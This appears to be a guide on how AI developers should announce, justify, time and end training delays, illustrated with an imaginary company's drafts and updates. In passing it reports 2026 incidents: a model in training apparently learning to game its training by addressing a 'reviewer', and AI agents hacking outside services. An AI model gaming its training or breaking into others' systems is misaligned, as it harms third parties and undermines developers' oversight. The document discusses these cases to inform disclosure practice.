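A developer can't write the headlines, but it can say which stage is affected in the announcement's title, where a hurried editor will see it. The title could read, "We will start training our next model eight weeks late. Current products are not affected." The text can then give a yes or no on whether the developer has stopped each of the four activities in Alaga and Schuett's scheme (training, release, access to existing models and publication of research), and also internal use. This takes five lines and leaves critics little to discover later. The 2026 headlines are good evidence that people lose track of the stage, but the claim that a clearer title would help is only a judgment.

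### The reason, and whether something went wrong

If no incident caused the delay, the company should say so, because many people will otherwise assume that one did. The denial should also mention any earlier incidents and link to the company's reports on them. A company whose models broke into other people's systems in July might truthfully say that no incident caused this delay, but someone who learns about the break-ins afterwards may feel tricked.

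If an incident did cause the delay, the experiments suggest that it helps to explain how the company found the problem and why it is speaking now. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the discovery well. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign that it was learning to game its training, and went back to a version from before the behaviour began, discarding three days of training. Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. However, it published all this about six months after the rollback, so the disclosure was not prompt.

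The company should say how many outsiders it harmed, even if some don't want to be named. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked four unnamed services as well as Hugging Face. The number lets the public judge the scale of the incident, and the victims can still decide whether to come forward.

A delay may also serve the company's commercial interests, for example by protecting its most valuable product from theft. In our judgment, it is probably better to admit this in the announcement, even if the drafter would rather leave it out. People will work it out anyway, and they may trust a company more if it volunteers a fact that makes it look less noble.

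### How long, and what has to change

A fixed-length pause is easy to check and end, but it may run out before the safeguards are ready. An open-ended pause avoids that problem, but nobody can tell whether it has lasted too long. A developer can combine the two by giving the earliest restart date and promising to publish a decision by then. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should avoid promising release dates and should plan in advance how to use the chips that a pause leaves idle.

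The announcement should include the original start date as well as the new one. When OpenAI left out the dates of its August pause, some forum readers thought the vagueness was deliberate, and one speculated that the pause was an excuse for weak finances.

The company also needs to state what must change before it restarts. If it says only "when we are confident", it keeps the most freedom, but outsiders can't tell what it is waiting for. Companies can be more exact. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. In April it froze changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before using it in another training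 run. It described these measures on 31 August, long after the freeze had ended, and did not publish the teams' criteria.

The criterion for ending the delay should follow from the reason for it, and the company must be able to fail it. If the reason is the risk of theft, the criterion might be that outside testers can't steal the model's weights in ten days. Alignment is harder to reduce to a test, but the company could name the behaviour it is measuring and the highest rate it will accept, while keeping the test questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass them.

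The company can judge the result itself, which is fast, or let an evaluator publish an opinion, which is more convincing. Giving the evaluator a veto would be the most convincing option, but few boards will accept it. A published opinion seems the best compromise for a short delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He also asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". One company can't set the pace for the whole frontier, but it can make its own pauses more predictable by using the same kind of criteria each time.

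### What to hold back, and whom to tell first

The company should leave out anything that would help an attacker, such as an unrepaired flaw, the location of the weights or the exact behaviour that sets off its monitoring software. Security criteria need special care because a detailed list of what the company must fix also reveals its weak points. OpenAI handled a similar problem sensibly in *Path to Astra*. It disclosed that Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test, and that OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, but it didn't describe the flaws.

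When a company leaves something out of its announcement, it is better to say so, along with roughly what kind of thing is missing and when the company expects to publish it. Saying nothing is simpler, but if people find out, they will wonder what else is missing. The company can show the withheld material to an evaluator in confidence. The statement need not feel empty as a result. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that organisations often avoid details early in a crisis because the facts may change, and suggest that explaining how and why they are confessing can partly make up for the missing detail.

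A developer that is slowing down should first tell anyone who might be harmed, then any government agency that could protect them. The evaluator should already have the original training schedule. The developer can tell employees shortly before the public, so that they don't learn about their own work from the news. A publicly listed company can't tell favoured investors early.

A developer should have its public statement ready before it contacts anyone outside the company. When a White House official told Axios about the Astra delay, OpenAI published its own post the same day. If a company had still been debating its wording, the official's account would have been the only public one.

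Alaga and Schuett describe three ways to tell rivals about a dangerous capability: write to them directly, publish the news, or tell a third party that passes it on. For an ordinary delay, publishing is enough, and a private message to a competitor about training dates would raise antitrust concerns. A third party is the better choice if rivals may be about to build the same dangerous capability and the public shouldn't yet know about it.

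### Choosing the day

The company could announce a slowdown alongside its quarterly results, where investors can see what it will cost, but the press would then treat it mainly as a financial story. A separate post reaches more people. If the company needs to do both, it should publish them on the same day and give the same reason in each, so that nobody can accuse it of telling investors and the public different things. It should tell private investors in a funding round about the slowdown before they sign.

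Most advisers would also recommend keeping the announcement away from product launches. That is good advice, but Anthropic could hardly have found a week without one in the autumn of 2026. A developer could more easily adopt a rule, such as publishing within five working days of the decision whatever else is happening, and state the date of the decision in the announcement. A critic could still complain about the timing, but would have to explain why the company had made the decision that week.

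Even a rule won't prevent all criticism. Alberto listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay, and publishing it on a different day that month probably wouldn't have changed that. The drafter should aim to persuade people who haven't made up their minds.

### Updates and the restart

The developer should publish updates on fixed dates, even if it has little to report. If it writes only when it has good news, people will learn to treat silence as bad news. In each update, it should report on each of the original criteria.

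A restart is often partial, and the company can say so. Anthropic reported that by the end of August 2026 it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but that some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed an updated version of the software that detects escape attempts. This was clear, but it would have been better to include the number of environments in each group.

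When the last criterion is met, the company should announce the restart the same day, under its own title, and say what it did with the time. Experiments on consumers offer some support for this, suggesting that a company gains credibility from an early disclosure only if it follows up with action.

### Four ways to involve rivals

The drafter also has to decide whether the announcement should ask anything of other developers.

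| Form | Cost to the developer | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unilateral statement | The delay | Rivals learn that one company has slowed | They may ignore it |
| Unilateral statement inviting others | The delay, and criticism if it asks for more than it gives | A willing rival has an opportunity to follow | It can sound like a demand |
| Matching pledge | Nothing until a rival acts, then the promised delay | A rival that fears slowing alone has some reassurance | It may never take effect, and it carries the most antitrust risk for one company acting alone |
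| Joint announcement through a neutral body | Months of negotiation, then a delay that rivals share | Several developers slow together | It is too slow for an emergency and needs legal advice |

A matching pledge is likely to delay a company less than an unconditional one, but it is also less convincing, because the company may never have to act on it. If a company promises to match a four-week delay and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will slow down, it expects to lose one week on average, compared with four if it delays regardless of what the rival does.

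Inviting rivals to slow down has had mixed results. Anthropic's September call for a slowdown included a promise about embedded evaluators, and OpenAI quickly matched that promise. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) complained that being watched was the only thing Anthropic had agreed to do alone, and that any real slowdown always depended on others. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company should ask rivals for no more than it is already doing.

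The employees' letter of July 2026 is the closest thing to a joint announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it for the companies' later training pauses. One of them, Roon, a popular commentator on X, asked for the next pause to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Both companies had just had such events, which is the other explanation for the pauses.

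For most delays, a plain statement is the safest choice. A company that also wants a law can publish its proposal separately and address it to lawmakers. The company would need to set up any joint scheme long before an emergency. In Alaga and Schuett's version, each developer's contract with a shared auditor would already allow the auditor to warn the other developers.

### Two statements about the same delay

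Northmoor, an imaginary company, planned to start pretraining its next model on 1 March. It has decided to wait eight weeks while it improves its protection against theft, and smaller research will continue. Its first draft is 80 words long:

> Safety has always come first at Northmoor. Today we are announcing a pause in the development of our most powerful AI. Progress is now so fast that the whole industry must act, and we call on every leading developer to stop training new models until proper safeguards exist. We will spend the next eight weeks strengthening our own safeguards and will resume when we are confident in them. Meanwhile, we look forward to launching Northmoor 5 on Thursday.

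The second draft is the same length. Calder is an imaginary evaluator.

> We are delaying pretraining, the first stage of training our next model, from 1 March to at least 26 April, to protect it from theft. Smaller experiments and all current products will continue. No incident prompted this. We will start only when every copy of our model weights is on isolated servers and outside testers have tried and failed to steal one. The evaluator Calder, which holds our original schedule, will publish whether we have met both conditions. We will report progress every two weeks.

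| What changed | What Northmoor gains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It names the stage | Customers are less likely to expect late products | Evidence: misleading headlines in 2026 |
| It says what continues | Nobody can later "expose" the smaller experiments | Judgment |
| It gives the reason and rules out an incident | There is less room for rumours | Judgment; the experiments on explaining a confession concern actual wrongdoing |
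| It gives both dates | Outsiders can measure the delay | Judgment |
| It sets two conditions | Outsiders can tell whether the time was well spent | Judgment |
| An evaluator reports on them | People don't have to rely on Northmoor's word | Economic theory about costly signals |
| It makes no demand on rivals | There is less reason to call it hypocritical, and less antitrust risk | Evidence: one press reaction, and past legal cases |
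| It leaves out the launch | The delay doesn't look like publicity for a product | Judgment; critics' complaints in 2026 |
| It promises regular updates | Silence in April won't start rumours | Judgment |

The second draft also has drawbacks. Rivals learn that they have until at least 26 April, and if the testers break in, that will become public. It also leaves a loophole, since Northmoor could hire weak testers or give them only one afternoon. A longer page linked from the statement should identify the testers and give their time limit and starting access. It could also estimate how much of the eight weeks the smaller experiments will recover. If they recover two, the real delay is about six weeks, and it is better for Northmoor to disclose that than for a critic to work it out.

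### Week eight

On 26 April, Northmoor has met only one of its two conditions. It publishes this update:

> We are not starting pretraining today, the earliest date we gave, because we have met only one of our two conditions. Every copy of our model weights is now on isolated servers, but on 14 April outside testers reached one copy through an administrator's account. We have closed that route and found no sign that anyone else used it. The testers will try again from 10 to 21 May. By 28 May we will publish the result, Calder's opinion of it and our decision. Both conditions still apply. Smaller experiments and all current products continue.

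The experiments on confession fit this update better than the original announcement. Northmoor now has a failure to report, and Calder will report it if Northmoor doesn't. The update explains how the company learned of the problem, which is one of the two kinds of information that raised trust in the experiments. Northmoor mentions the administrator's account only after closing that route, and it promises a decision by 28 May, but not a restart.

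Northmoor's managers may want to start training anyway and finish the repairs along the way. They may be right to, if the second condition turns out to be stricter than the danger requires. In that case they should publish the old condition, the new one, their reasons and Calder's opinion before training begins. If they quietly replace the condition, people will have little reason to believe Northmoor the next time it sets one.

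### How announcements go wrong

Most of the common failures are easy to spot in a draft, and some are easier to spot a few weeks later:

- The headline says "pause" when only one stage is slowing. This shows when the list of what continues is longer than the list of what has stopped. Journalists can also add the exaggeration themselves, as in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, an item about OpenAI's partial slowdown in August.
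- There is a deadline but no criteria. This shows on the day the deadline arrives, when the company can say that eight weeks have passed but not what is safer.
- The company demands more of its rivals than it gives up itself. To check for this, the drafter can write both in the same units. If, like Anthropic, the company wants the law to require a longer wait than its own, the statement has to explain why.
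- A product launches in the same week. OpenAI disclosed the restart of its largest training run on 1 September and released Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with those opening words. A company that has just spent weeks urging caution could at least choose a calmer slogan.
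- The restart is quiet. This shows when the date turns up in the middle of a document about something else. OpenAI's did, several paragraphs into a long post about Astra's capabilities and safeguards. Northmoor could avoid this with one sentence under its own title: "We began pretraining today, 31 May, thirteen weeks later than planned."
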